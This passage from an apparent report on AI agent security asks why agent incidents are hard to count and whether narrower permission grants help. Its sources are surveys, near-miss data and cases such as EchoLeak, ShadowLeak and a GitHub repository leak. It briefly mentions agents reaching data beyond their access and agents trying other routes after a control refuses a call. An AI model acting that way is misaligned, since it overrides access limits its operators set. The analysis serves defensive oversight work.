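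The sponsors' commercial interests may influence which questions a survey includes and which results its press release puts first, though they do not make the answers false. Respondents may also lack the information they need to answer. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organizations surveyed could not clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. Such organizations would struggle to count the incidents their agents had caused.

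### Failures that nobody counts

In the survey of 1,100 decision-makers, three quarters reported at least one security issue or warning sign related to AI in the past year. About a quarter reported that an agent had accessed data it should not have. These figures count organizations rather than failures per task, so a company whose agents made one mistake in a million calls would count the same as one whose agents failed every day.

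Case reports cannot show how often incidents occur either, because researchers look for flaws in well-known products and companies may keep their own agents' mistakes private. The lack of known victims is also weak evidence that nobody exploited a flaw, particularly in cases like ShadowLeak, where the theft might have left no trace on the customer's computers.

Failures that a control prevented are even harder to count. If software refuses a call, the agent may try something else, and people may never investigate why it made the call. SecureWorld reports that 36% of one group of respondents caught a near-miss, but this covers only the near-misses that someone noticed.

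It is also hard to say how many failures narrower grants would have prevented. One would fairly clearly have prevented the failure in the GitHub demonstration, because the task did not require access to the private repositories. EchoLeak is harder to judge because Copilot was meant to search across a user's mail and files. Excluding mail from outsiders might have blocked the attack, but it would also have kept Copilot from answering questions about that mail. An attacker facing a narrower grant might also have found another route, and a report of one successful attack cannot show whether another route existed.

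Comparing incident rates between companies with narrow and broad grants would help, but only if the companies used agents for similar work. A company may restrict its agents because they handle dangerous jobs or because it has already had an incident. Its incident rate could then be higher than a less restrictive company's, even if the restrictions work.
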